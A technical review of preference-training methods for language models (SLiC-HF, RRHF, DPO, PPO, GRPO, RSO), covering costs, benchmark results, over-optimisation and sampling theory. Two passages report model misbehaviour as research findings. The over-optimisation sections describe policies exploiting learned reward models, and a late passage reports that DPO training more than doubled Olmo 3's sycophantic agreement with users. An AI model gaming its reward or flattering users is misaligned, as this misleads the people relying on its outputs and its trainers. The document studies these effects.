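Their length control is rough because it compares averages within groups, and the posts in a group may differ between the two systems. Stiennon and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from the two policies and the log of the ratio of summary lengths. They set that ratio to 1 to estimate the win rate at equal length. By this method, length explained about a third of the gap between OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter SFT and PPO models.

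OpenAI had also set a limit of 48 tokens, and its PPO models tended to write close to it. Their average length therefore reflects that limit as well as what raters like.

Both methods' tendency towards longer summaries may come from the human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and human judges 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 66.0% of the time and human judges 76.2%. A reward model with this bias undervalues concise writing. Google's judge models were trained on the same comparisons.

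### Is SLiC-HF as good as RLHF?

The 770-million-parameter T5 model matched an OpenAI model eight times its size because of T5 rather than SLiC-HF, since the two models were already level after SFT. T5 reads the whole post with one network and writes the summary with another, while OpenAI's model does both with a single network. Their pretraining also differed.

OpenAI's model generated summaries by taking the most probable token at every step, whereas SLiC-HF used a beam search that kept four partial summaries. Calibration is meant to make beam search work better, so some of SLiC-HF's performance may depend on using beam search.

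Google's judge had 11 billion parameters and OpenAI's reward model had about 6 billion, but the judge was only about as accurate at predicting human choices. It is unknown whether the judge still gave better labels on the base policy's own samples.

SLiC-HF also depends, less obviously, on the human comparisons used to train its judge. OpenAI collected them over several rounds, and its breakdown by source implies that a PPO-trained policy generated at least one of the two summaries in about 23% of them. The judge therefore learned partly from feedback on PPO's outputs. A team that had never run PPO would not have those comparisons and might get a weaker judge.

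The comparison lacks an experiment that trains the same T5 model with PPO and with SLiC-HF, using the same reward model and decoding method for both. Without one, the human tests support only the conclusion that one complete system, SLiC-HF with T5, roughly matched another, OpenAI's 2020 PPO model.

Nor is PPO the strongest form of RLHF on this task. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared it with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which has no value model. RLOO samples k outputs for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average for the others:

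Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

If four summaries earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and the first has one of 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. Training raises the probability of the whole summary when this number is positive and lowers it when it is negative. Starting from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers had GPT-4 compare outputs for 1,000 test posts with the reference summaries:

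| Method | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% |
| PPO | 67.6% |
| DPO | 66.6% |

Ahmadian and colleagues did not test SLiC, but DPO, the most similar method they tested, did about as well as PPO, which fits the SLiC-HF result. RLOO's win rate was ten points higher than both. These win rates are not corrected for length. Even so, because RLOO did better than PPO, matching PPO does not establish that a ranking-calibration loss would match reinforcement learning in general.

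### Memory and sampling costs

The case for SLiC-HF on cost is stronger than the case on quality. With p as the number of parameters in the policy, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues compare the methods as follows:

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SLiC-HF, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | reward, value, SFT | ranking | none |
| Sampled outputs | 1 million | 800,000 | none |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
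| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Sampling and scoring in parallel | within a batch | whole training set | not needed |
| Reuse of encoded posts | no | yes | not needed |

The table's figure of 800,000 outputs conflicts with the paper's text, which gives eight samples for each of 123,169 posts, or about 985,000 in total. The figure may instead be the number of comparisons, since seven comparisons for each of 117,000 training posts come to 819,000.

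SLiC-HF reduces waiting time but not the number of samples, because its policy stays fixed during sampling and the outputs can be generated in parallel. The SLiC-HF paper gives PPO's batch size as 512, but OpenAI used 512 only for its 1.3-billion-parameter model and 256 for the larger one. In batches of 256, PPO needs about 3,900 consecutive rounds to generate a million outputs. A SLiC-HF training step takes about as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step.

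OpenAI's larger PPO run took about 320 GPU-days. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues report no equivalent figure, so the total compute saving is uncertain. The table also leaves out the resources needed for the judge, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model that the developer has to train and run about 800,000 times, although the policy has only 770 million parameters. The final stage of SLiC-HF needs memory for only p parameters, but an earlier stage needs a machine that can hold the judge.

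The fourfold saving in memory applies only to the weights. The widely used Adam optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter it trains, so a model in training takes up about four times as much memory as a frozen one. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen, for a total of 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 units, while SLiC-HF needs 4. If all the models are the same size and use the same numerical precision, the ratio is therefore 2.5 to 1. (This leaves out the memory for intermediate calculations, which depends on batch size and text length.)

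### Which savings remain against GRPO?

Ranking calibration has lost much of its memory advantage over reinforcement learning since 2023. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which needs no value model because it calculates an output's advantage as its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO still has a reward model and a reference model, but developers often drop one or both. For example, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves out the KL penalty, and with it the reference model, partly to save memory. In mathematics, a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model.

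The same calculation as before gives:

| Method | Copies of the weights | Memory with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 10 units |
| GRPO or RLOO | 3 | 6 units |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 2 | 5 units |
| GRPO without KL penalty or reward model | 1 | 4 units |
| SLiC-HF | 1 | 4 units |

On a maths task, SLiC-HF may have no memory advantage. A summary has no answer that a program can check, so reinforcement learning still needs a reward model for summarisation. Dropping the KL penalty is also riskier with a learned reward, which the policy can exploit.

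GRPO saves memory but needs more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of at least 64 as typical for stable training. Summarisation may need fewer, given how well RLOO did with two or four.

The saving from reusing encoded inputs has shrunk as well. All the outputs in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so the software can process the prompt once for the whole group. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) applies a similar idea to the training step, with an attention method that shares the prompt's calculations among its outputs. SLiC-HF has an advantage only across rounds, where its encodings stay valid because its base policy never changes.

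Developers have also reduced the waiting. In *LlamaRL* (2025), one group of processors generates new outputs while another trains on earlier ones. The outputs come from a slightly older version of the policy, but the effect on quality was negligible once this was corrected for. Training becomes less stable as the outputs get older. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few outputs then dominate each update. Its method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and it stayed stable with outputs up to 128 training steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method reusing old samples matched or beat GRPO on maths and programming.

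These systems still have to generate text throughout training and coordinate two groups of processors. SLiC-HF avoids both, which is probably its most durable advantage. A developer can sample once, inspect the pairs, and reuse them for every trial of a new margin or learning rate, whereas each GRPO trial needs its own samples.

### Larger models and more candidates

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also tested whether SLiC-HF improves with a bigger policy or more samples per post. They used the ranking model to compute win rates against the human references.

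| Policy | Candidates per post | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 770M | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| SFT, 11B | – | 24.1 | 62.34% |
| SLiC-HF, 770M | 8 | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| SLiC-HF, 770M | 64 | 40.5 | 86.41% |
| SLiC-HF, 11B | 8 | 36.9 | 96.10% |

By this measure, SLiC-HF improved the small model more than a 14-fold increase in size did. The larger model also seems to have benefited more from SLiC-HF, which multiplied the odds of beating the reference by about 15 at 11 billion parameters, compared with about 8 at 770 million. But no human raters judged the 11-billion-parameter model's summaries. The ranking model had also labelled that policy's training pairs, so the policy's 96% score may partly reflect the ranking model's biases.

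Using 64 candidates instead of 8 raised the win rate by only 0.2 points and made the summaries 2.5 words longer, and it required 63 comparisons per post instead of 7. One likely reason for the small gain is that 32 of the 63 pairs still come from the tournament's first round, where the ranking model compares random samples. The extra candidates also come from the same base policy at the same temperature, so many may resemble the first eight. A developer with spare compute should therefore use it for a larger policy before sampling more candidates.

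### Over-optimisation without a reward model

PPO can over-optimise its reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, until summaries with higher predicted rewards were worse. Training directly on preference pairs might seem to avoid this, since the policy never searches for outputs that a reward model scores highly.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 existing TL;DR pairs with DPO, SLiC and identity preference optimisation (IPO), using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the reference summaries. For all three losses, win rates rose at first as the trained model moved away from the reference model,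 then fell as it moved further.

They fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on PPO-style RLHF:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a is three times b, the peak is at d ≈ 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a rise followed by a fall, but not this particular formula.

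With weak regularisation, the models usually performed best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models suffered most and the 6.9-billion-parameter ones least. SLiC and DPO behaved alike, while IPO was more stable. The shapes of the losses suggest why. With G as the log-likelihood gap between the two outputs, the IPO loss is

L = (β(G − G_ref) − 1)²

It narrows the gap if the gap grows beyond 1/β. DPO keeps widening the gap, while SLiC stops widening it at 1/β but never narrows it. A small β also makes SLiC stop late, since at β = 0.01 the gap must grow by 100 before the loss reaches zero.

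For SLiC and DPO, neither the training loss nor the share of training pairs in the right order predicted the win rate. Similarly, in the direct-training run in the SLiC-HF work, the loss fell normally while the summaries kept getting longer. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but the win rate still fell eventually.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in no training pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, all equally likely under the reference model. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no rater has compared C with either. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. A policy that splits all the probability evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C and splits the rest evenly. The SLiC loss is even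 less restrictive, because its total over the two pairs is the same whenever the log-probabilities of A and B differ by no more than 1/β. In a small simulation with one preference pair, all three losses moved probability to sequences that were not in the training data.

These results apply only indirectly to SLiC-HF. The loss tested was hinge-norm and the pairs came from other models, whereas SLiC-HF usually draws its pairs from the base policy and adds the regularisation term. In the example, that term would break the tie in favour of A or B if either was the regularisation target. It is less clear whether the term prevents over-optimisation in practice.

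### Reweighting old pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested a similar term with DPO, and a remedy of their own. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR pairs labelled by a "golden" reward model, and used the same reward model to judge the results. With β at 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, as did DPO with an added SFT loss. A mismatch between labeller and judge can't explain the decline, since they were the same model. The result is some evidence that SLiC-HF's regularisation term would not prevent the decline either.

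Their explanation starts from the DPO loss near the beginning of training. With ρ for the change in the gap, G − G_ref, the loss is approximately

L ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The second term widens the gap and the third limits it. The third term would act like a KL penalty if the current model had written the outputs. But an earlier model wrote the outputs in a fixed dataset, so the third term limits the gap less reliably as training moves the policy away from that model.

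The remedy multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = [P(y+|x) / P_ref(y+|x)] × [P(y−|x) / P_ref(y−|x)]

Suppose training has lowered the preferred output's log-likelihood from −40 to −42 and the rejected output's from −41 to −46. The pair's weight is then e⁻² × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0009, so it has almost no further effect. Ordinary DPO would keep training on the pair, although the model now rarely generates either output. An upper limit on the weight stops a few pairs from dominating training, and a limit of about 2.7 worked best.

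With this change and β at 0.01, the model's KL divergence levelled off at about 30, and its win rate did not collapse. In effect, the weights act as early stopping without a validation set. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with DPO and related losses but not with SLiC.

Their explanation only partly applies to SLiC. The hinge loss is linear until it reaches the margin, so it has no squared term for the weights to correct. The weights would still phase out pairs that the policy has moved away from, which could help in a long SLiC run. They should also suit sample-and-rank better than direct training, because the weighting method assumes that the pairs came from the reference model.

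## Dialogue: ranked responses against PPO

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on Anthropic's dialogue data with both PPO and RRHF, a ranking method that scores outputs by their average log-probability per token, using one reward model for both. The two methods performed about equally well. The summarisation work had not included such a comparison. Later comparisons on dialogue and open-ended chat have mostly favoured PPO and its successors, although the newest ones test DPO rather than SLiC or RRHF.

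### One starting model and one reward model

Yuan and colleagues used three starting models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, which had only been pretrained; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca fine-tuned further on the preferred replies in Anthropic's data. For each prompt, the starting model wrote four replies, and RRHF trained on these and the two replies already in the dataset. A public reward model ranked the replies for RRHF, supplied the reward for PPO and scored the finished models. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

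| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, further fine-tuned | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF's training replies here came from diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling each other. When the replies came instead from top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random and which PPO also used, RRHF starting from Alpaca scored −0.96. Best-of-4, which samples four replies from Alpaca without RRHF training and keeps the one with the highest reward, scored −0.97. RRHF therefore matched best-of-4 while generating only one reply per prompt at test time.

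The 0.07 lead over PPO is small. In the dataset, the preferred replies average −1.24 and the rejected ones −1.48, a gap of 0.24, and three runs of RRHF with diverse beam search ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. The lead is larger when both methods start from LLaMA, but it may have little to do with the loss. RRHF could learn from the dataset's replies, while PPO could learn only from LLaMA's own replies, which are poor.

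Crowdworkers then compared replies from the Alpaca models in pairs, with 100 pairs per test. Against the preferred replies in the dataset, RRHF won 59, tied 30 and lost 11. Against PPO, it won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. Yuan and colleagues correctly call RRHF and PPO comparable in their abstract, although they write in their results that RRHF outperforms PPO. RRHF won 52% of the pairs that had a winner, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 66%. The workers also agreed on only 57.7% of the pairs that several of them judged, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

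Yuan and colleagues took the settings for their PPO baseline from trlX, an open-source library that had published them for a different model with 6 billion parameters. PPO raised the reward from all three starting points, so the baseline worked. But Yuan and colleagues describe PPO as sensitive to its settings, and settings chosen for another model are unlikely to be the best for Alpaca. The draw is therefore good evidence that RRHF can match PPO as a small team might run it from a library, but weaker evidence about how well PPO performs when experts tune it.

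In a separate test on completing film reviews, Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with other researchers' published PPO results. The reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. RRHF scored 0.799 when trained only on the model's own samples, and PPO without a KL penalty scored 0.796. RRHF's score rose to 0.861 when it was also trained on the dataset's own completions, which again suggests that its advantage came from the extra text.

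Removing the ranking loss in the earlier ablation lowered the dialogue reward from −1.03 to −1.14, which implies that the loss produced about three quarters of the gain over the untrained Alpaca's −1.18. The rest of the gain is no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

Alpaca trained with PPO reached a reward similar to that of Alpaca trained with RRHF, but it did not learn to rank replies by human preference. It gave the human-preferred reply the higher average log-probability in only 46% of test pairs, compared with 62% after RRHF. This fits RLHF's objective, which does not require likelihoods to rank outputs by quality.

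### A stronger PPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, put more effort into PPO and got a very different result. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data and scored the replies with a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. GPT-4 also compared each method's replies to 100 prompts with the dataset's preferred replies and with the SFT model's replies. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The table omits ties, which make up the rest of each 100.

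| Method | Wins against dataset | Losses against dataset | Wins against SFT | Losses against SFT | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | – | – | 0.532 |
| RRHF | 28 | 39 | 29 | 34 | 0.523 |
| PRO | 37 | 37 | 34 | 33 | 0.529 |
| DPO | 55 | 24 | 53 | 16 | 0.611 |
| Iterated DPO | 55 | 27 | 54 | 13 | 0.678 |
| PPO | 57 | 22 | 58 | 13 | 0.718 |

RRHF did no better than SFT, and neither did PRO, which uses a loss over a full ranking. Iterated DPO, which trains on the model's own replies with labels from a reward model, came closest to PPO.

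Xu and colleagues credit three techniques for PPO's performance. They rescale the advantages within each batch, use large batches (512 outputs by default, against 64 in their baseline), and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, which loosens the tie to the SFT model. These techniques raised the share of introductory programming problems solved from 18.0% to 44.4%, but raised the dialogue reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. Even the baseline PPO scored far higher than DPO and RRHF on dialogue.

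The strength of the KL penalty mattered more on dialogue. PPO's reward was 0.718 with β at 0.1 but 0.629 with β at 0.2, only slightly above DPO's. One poor setting could therefore remove most of PPO's lead, which is a reason for caution about the borrowed settings in the RRHF experiment.

But poor PPO settings cannot explain why RRHF failed to beat SFT. Xu and colleagues say they focused on DPO and PPO, and they give detailed settings for those methods but none for RRHF or PRO. A likely explanation is that they trained RRHF only on the dataset's two replies, without samples from the model. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, that version scored −1.31, worse than the untrained Alpaca. If Xu and colleagues did train RRHF this way, the 0.523 is a result for direct training and is weak evidence about RRHF with sampled replies.

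PPO and DPO were closer in direct comparisons than in reward. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO's 45 times and DPO's 29 times, with 26 ties, and agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of pairs. With only 100 pairs, neither result would be statistically significant alone, though both favor PPO.

Results on a second dataset, which labels safety and helpfulness separately, show how much an offline method can depend on the source of its pairs. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe replies 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe replies before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterated DPO from the same safety-tuned model, using the model's own replies as training data, raised the rate to 99.9%, but the helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 4.47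 for PPO from that model.

### SLiC-HF and RRHF on chat benchmarks

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the ranking losses with newer offline methods, but not with PPO. They tuned each method separately and used the original SLiC-HF formula, with the preferred reply as the regularisation target. In the "Base" set-up, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then trained it on existing pairs of replies from other models. In the "Instruct" set-up, they sampled five replies per prompt from a finished chat model and trained it on the best and worst, as judged by a ranking model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

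| Starting model | Before training | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 8.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 6.2% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

Both ranking losses improved every starting model, but neither matched DPO on this benchmark. Sampling from the model itself did not reliably narrow the gap. In the Instruct set-up, SLiC-HF's deficit to DPO fell from 4.2 points to 2.7 for Mistral but rose from 5.9 to 13.4 for Llama. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral Instruct model scored 18.9% with SLiC-HF and 16.3% with DPO.

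SLiC-HF may do poorly partly because it compares total log-likelihoods. SimPO compares per-token averages, and when Meng and colleagues replaced these with totals, its win rate on the Mistral Base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, close to SLiC-HF's 10.9%. The model also began to write long, repetitive replies. But RRHF uses averages too, and it scored only 11.6%. Its lack of a margin can't fully explain this, because SimPO without a margin scored 16.8%. Some of the remaining difference may arise because RRHF's ranking loss stops separating two replies once they are in the right order, while SimPO's smooth loss continues to separate them.

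SLiC-HF scored similarly in a newer test. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, followed the Base recipe with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, SLiC-HF scored 10.1% with Llama and 12.5% with Qwen, compared with 19.2% and 17.2% for DPO. The Llama model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.3 out of ten after SFT to 5.9 after SLiC-HF training.

Qu and colleagues also rescored the Llama Base models that Meng and colleagues had released. The original judge for Arena-Hard, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was no longer available, so they used GPT-4.1:

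| Model | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% |

With the new judge, the SFT model went from last place to first, above all eight preference-trained models, and SLiC-HF scored lowest. The same happened on a newer version of the benchmark. Qu and colleagues concluded that scores from the two judges may not be comparable and left Arena-Hard out of their main results. The change casts doubt on how much any of these methods improved the replies, but it gives no reason to think the original judge was biased against SLiC-HF.

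### Offline pairs against PPO and GRPO

The best recent test of sample-and-rank on chat uses DPO. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained four models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. For DPO, they sampled eight replies per prompt from the initial model before training, as SLiC-HF does. For PPO and GRPO, they also sampled eight replies per prompt, but during training, so each method used about 60,000 replies.

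The scores below are averages over three chat benchmarks. One benchmark is scored from −100 to 100, so the averages are not percentages. All four models went through the same SFT stage first, and none generated written reasoning before replying.

| Model | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
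| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

DPO achieved between 29% and 49% of GRPO's improvement over SFT. The methods ranked in a similar order when the models reasoned before replying. DPO, PPO and GRPO used equal numbers of samples, so PPO and GRPO most likely did better because their samples came from the policy as it changed during training.

There are other possible reasons. PPO and GRPO had a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, so they could move far from the starting model, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively. On two of the benchmarks, GRPO's replies were also about 166 words longer than the SFT model's and had nearly seven more bullet points. The language models that judged the replies may have scored these higher than people would, even though two of the three benchmarks corrected for length or style. In a small test, people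 compared GRPO models with each other and with a larger Llama model, but not with DPO.

Without the SFT stage, DPO's results depended heavily on the pretrained model. DPO raised Llama's score only from −28.4 to −24.0, while GRPO raised it to 9.8. An offline method can learn little from pairs of bad replies. On Qwen, DPO raised the score from −19.8 to 0.9 and GRPO raised it to 23.5, but PPO lowered it to −22.0, so reinforcement learning was not always safer than DPO.

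In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's loss and changed only how often they updated the model that writes the replies, which helps show whether the pairwise loss itself or the fixed samples are at fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real user prompts and used the same reward model throughout.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
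|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO scored well below GRPO on both benchmarks. When DPO trained on fresh samples at every step, it beat GRPO on one benchmark and trailed it by four points on the other. Most of offline DPO's deficit therefore came from its fixed samples. They did not test a hinge loss, but it would probably behave similarly, since it performed close to DPO in earlier comparisons.

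### A preparatory stage for reinforcement learning

Recent open recipes use offline preference training followed by reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check the model's answers. The earlier Tülu 3 models went through the same stages. Neither recipe uses a SLiC or RRHF loss for the middle stage. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe offline preference training as usually improving behaviour the model can already produce. They expect further progress to depend more on how developers combine such stages than on any single loss.

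Olmo 3 used the DPO stage to keep improving the model after imitation had stopped helping, and to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Training on the contrast between replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter one improved mathematics and programming. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through DPO performed better than one that had gone through SFT alone.

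This makes the offline loss a first step that takes little compute, rather than a substitute for reinforcement learning. Both stages were still in use in October 2026, when *WildTrace* (2026) described two separate runs on Olmo 3 7B models, one with a single epoch of DPO from the SFT model and the other with 450 steps of GRPO from Olmo 3's own DPO model. The DPO pairs also differ from sample-and-rank pairs because both replies come from outside models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data for one Olmo 3 model contained 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, another 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from the replies of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

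Such pairs can also teach unwanted habits. The same work measured how often Olmo 3 7B was sycophantic, agreeing with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 led to a lower rate than training only on the strong-against-weak pairs, so a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing the pairs without changing the loss.

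## Rejection sampling to bring training pairs closer to the target policy

SLiC-HF trains on pairs of outputs from the base policy. Filtering these outputs by reward before pairing them can bring the pairs closer to what the target policy would write, still without any sampling during training. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu et al., 2023), which also treats SLiC and DPO as classifiers, proposed this method and called it statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO). In the paper's automatic tests, RSO beat plain sample-and-rank with every loss, usually by less than three points.

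### The objection to SLiC and DPO

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a way to estimate the target policy, and argue that the training pairs should come from that policy. Neither direct training nor sample-and-rank does this. Suppose the target policy favours a kind of summary that the base policy writes once in 50 attempts. With eight samples per post, about 85% of posts would have no such summary, so most pairs would compare summaries that the finished model should rarely write.

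The objection is too strong if taken strictly. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a label for any two outputs, whichever model wrote them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if preferences follow this formula exactly, DPO with unlimited data reaches the same policy from any sampling distribution that gives every output nonzero probability. They also prove that if preferences depart from the formula, the source of the pairs affects the result even with unlimited data.

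For example, suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. The first two results each imply a reward gap of 1, so the formula predicts a gap of 2 between A and C, and a preference for A of 88%. No set of rewards fits all three results. Training moves the gap between A and C towards 1 if the sampler mostly produces A and C, or towards 2 if it mostly produces B, because comparisons with B then dominate.

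Sampling near the target is useful because real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly and real datasets are finite. The fit is then best on the kind of text the finished model will produce. However, this may reduce variety. Chen and colleagues show that sampling more heavily from the better outputs can concentrate the trained policy on a few of them. They prove this for IPO under certain conditions and a weaker version for DPO, but their results don't cover the hinge loss.

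### The acceptance rule

Nobody can sample from the target policy directly, because Z(x) in its formula is unknown. Rejection sampling, an old statistical technique, draws from an easier distribution and throws some of the draws away. Here the easier distribution is the base policy. The ratio of an output's target probability to its base probability is exp(r/β)/Z(x), and the largest value of this ratio is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward. Dividing one by the other cancels Z(x) and gives the probability of keeping an output:

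exp((r(x,y) − r_max) / β)

RSO uses this rule as follows:

1. Sample 64 outputs for each prompt from the base policy, with the same temperature and top-k as in SLiC-HF.
2. Compare each output with one random baseline output from the same policy. If the ranking model gives the output a probability p of being better, its reward is log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with the probability above. Remove the accepted ones from the pool, recalculate r_max, and repeat until there are eight.
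4. Form four pairs from the eight outputs and label them with the ranking model.
5. Train the base policy on the pairs with a hinge or logistic loss.

With rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, the acceptance probabilities in the first pass are:

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

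If the base policy writes these four outputs equally often and β is 0.5, a newly accepted output is the best one 66% of the time, and the others 24%, 9% and 1% of the time. Those are exactly the target policy's probabilities.

As β approaches zero, RSO accepts only the best remaining output each time, so it keeps the eight with the highest rewards. This is close to what language-model developers usually mean by "rejection sampling". As Lambert describes it, they score a batch of samples, often 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and fine-tune on the best with the ordinary SFT loss. When β is very large, RSO accepts nearly every output, which is close to sampling directly from the base policy.

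Liu and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on TL;DR, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the ranking model. They see β as how far to trust the reward. A tiny β is also risky because it favors the top eight of 64 outputs, which have similar rewards, so the ranking model is more likely to mislabel pairs of them.

### How closely 64 samples match the target

The rule is exact only with an unlimited supply of candidates. In the example, once RSO accepts the best output, r_max drops to 1.5 and the other three have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. A developer who wanted four outputs from this pool would get all four, whatever β is. RSO keeps 8 of 64 candidates, so it can be more selective, but it cannot keep an output that the base policy did not generate among those 64.

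The shortage gets worse quickly as β falls. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a reward gap of 1 between a typical sample and the best possible one. If β is 0.1, the acceptance probability is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. A developer limited to 64 samples still gets eight outputs, because r_max comes from the pool, but they may be far from the target distribution.

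*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a formal bound for a related rule, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the target and the resulting distribution is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

With 64 samples, the bound is 0.02 at λ = 0.5 but 86 at λ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful. The rewards in RSO can cover a wider range. If they run from −2 to 2, β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.125, and the bound is 11.6. The true distance may be much smaller, but this theory doesn't guarantee that 64 samples are enough. RSO also has to pick eight outputs from the pool instead of one.

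RSO's settings also don't match the argument for the method. Liu and colleagues use β = 0.5 to select outputs but γ = 0.05 in the loss. When two outputs differ in reward by 1, the gap between their log-likelihoods is 2 larger under the target policy used for selection than under the base policy. Fitting a logistic loss with γ = 0.05 to labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula would increase the gap by 20. The pairs therefore come from a policy that favors high-reward outputs much less strongly than the policy that minimizes the loss. RSO moves the pairs in the right direction, but the support for it has to come from experiments.

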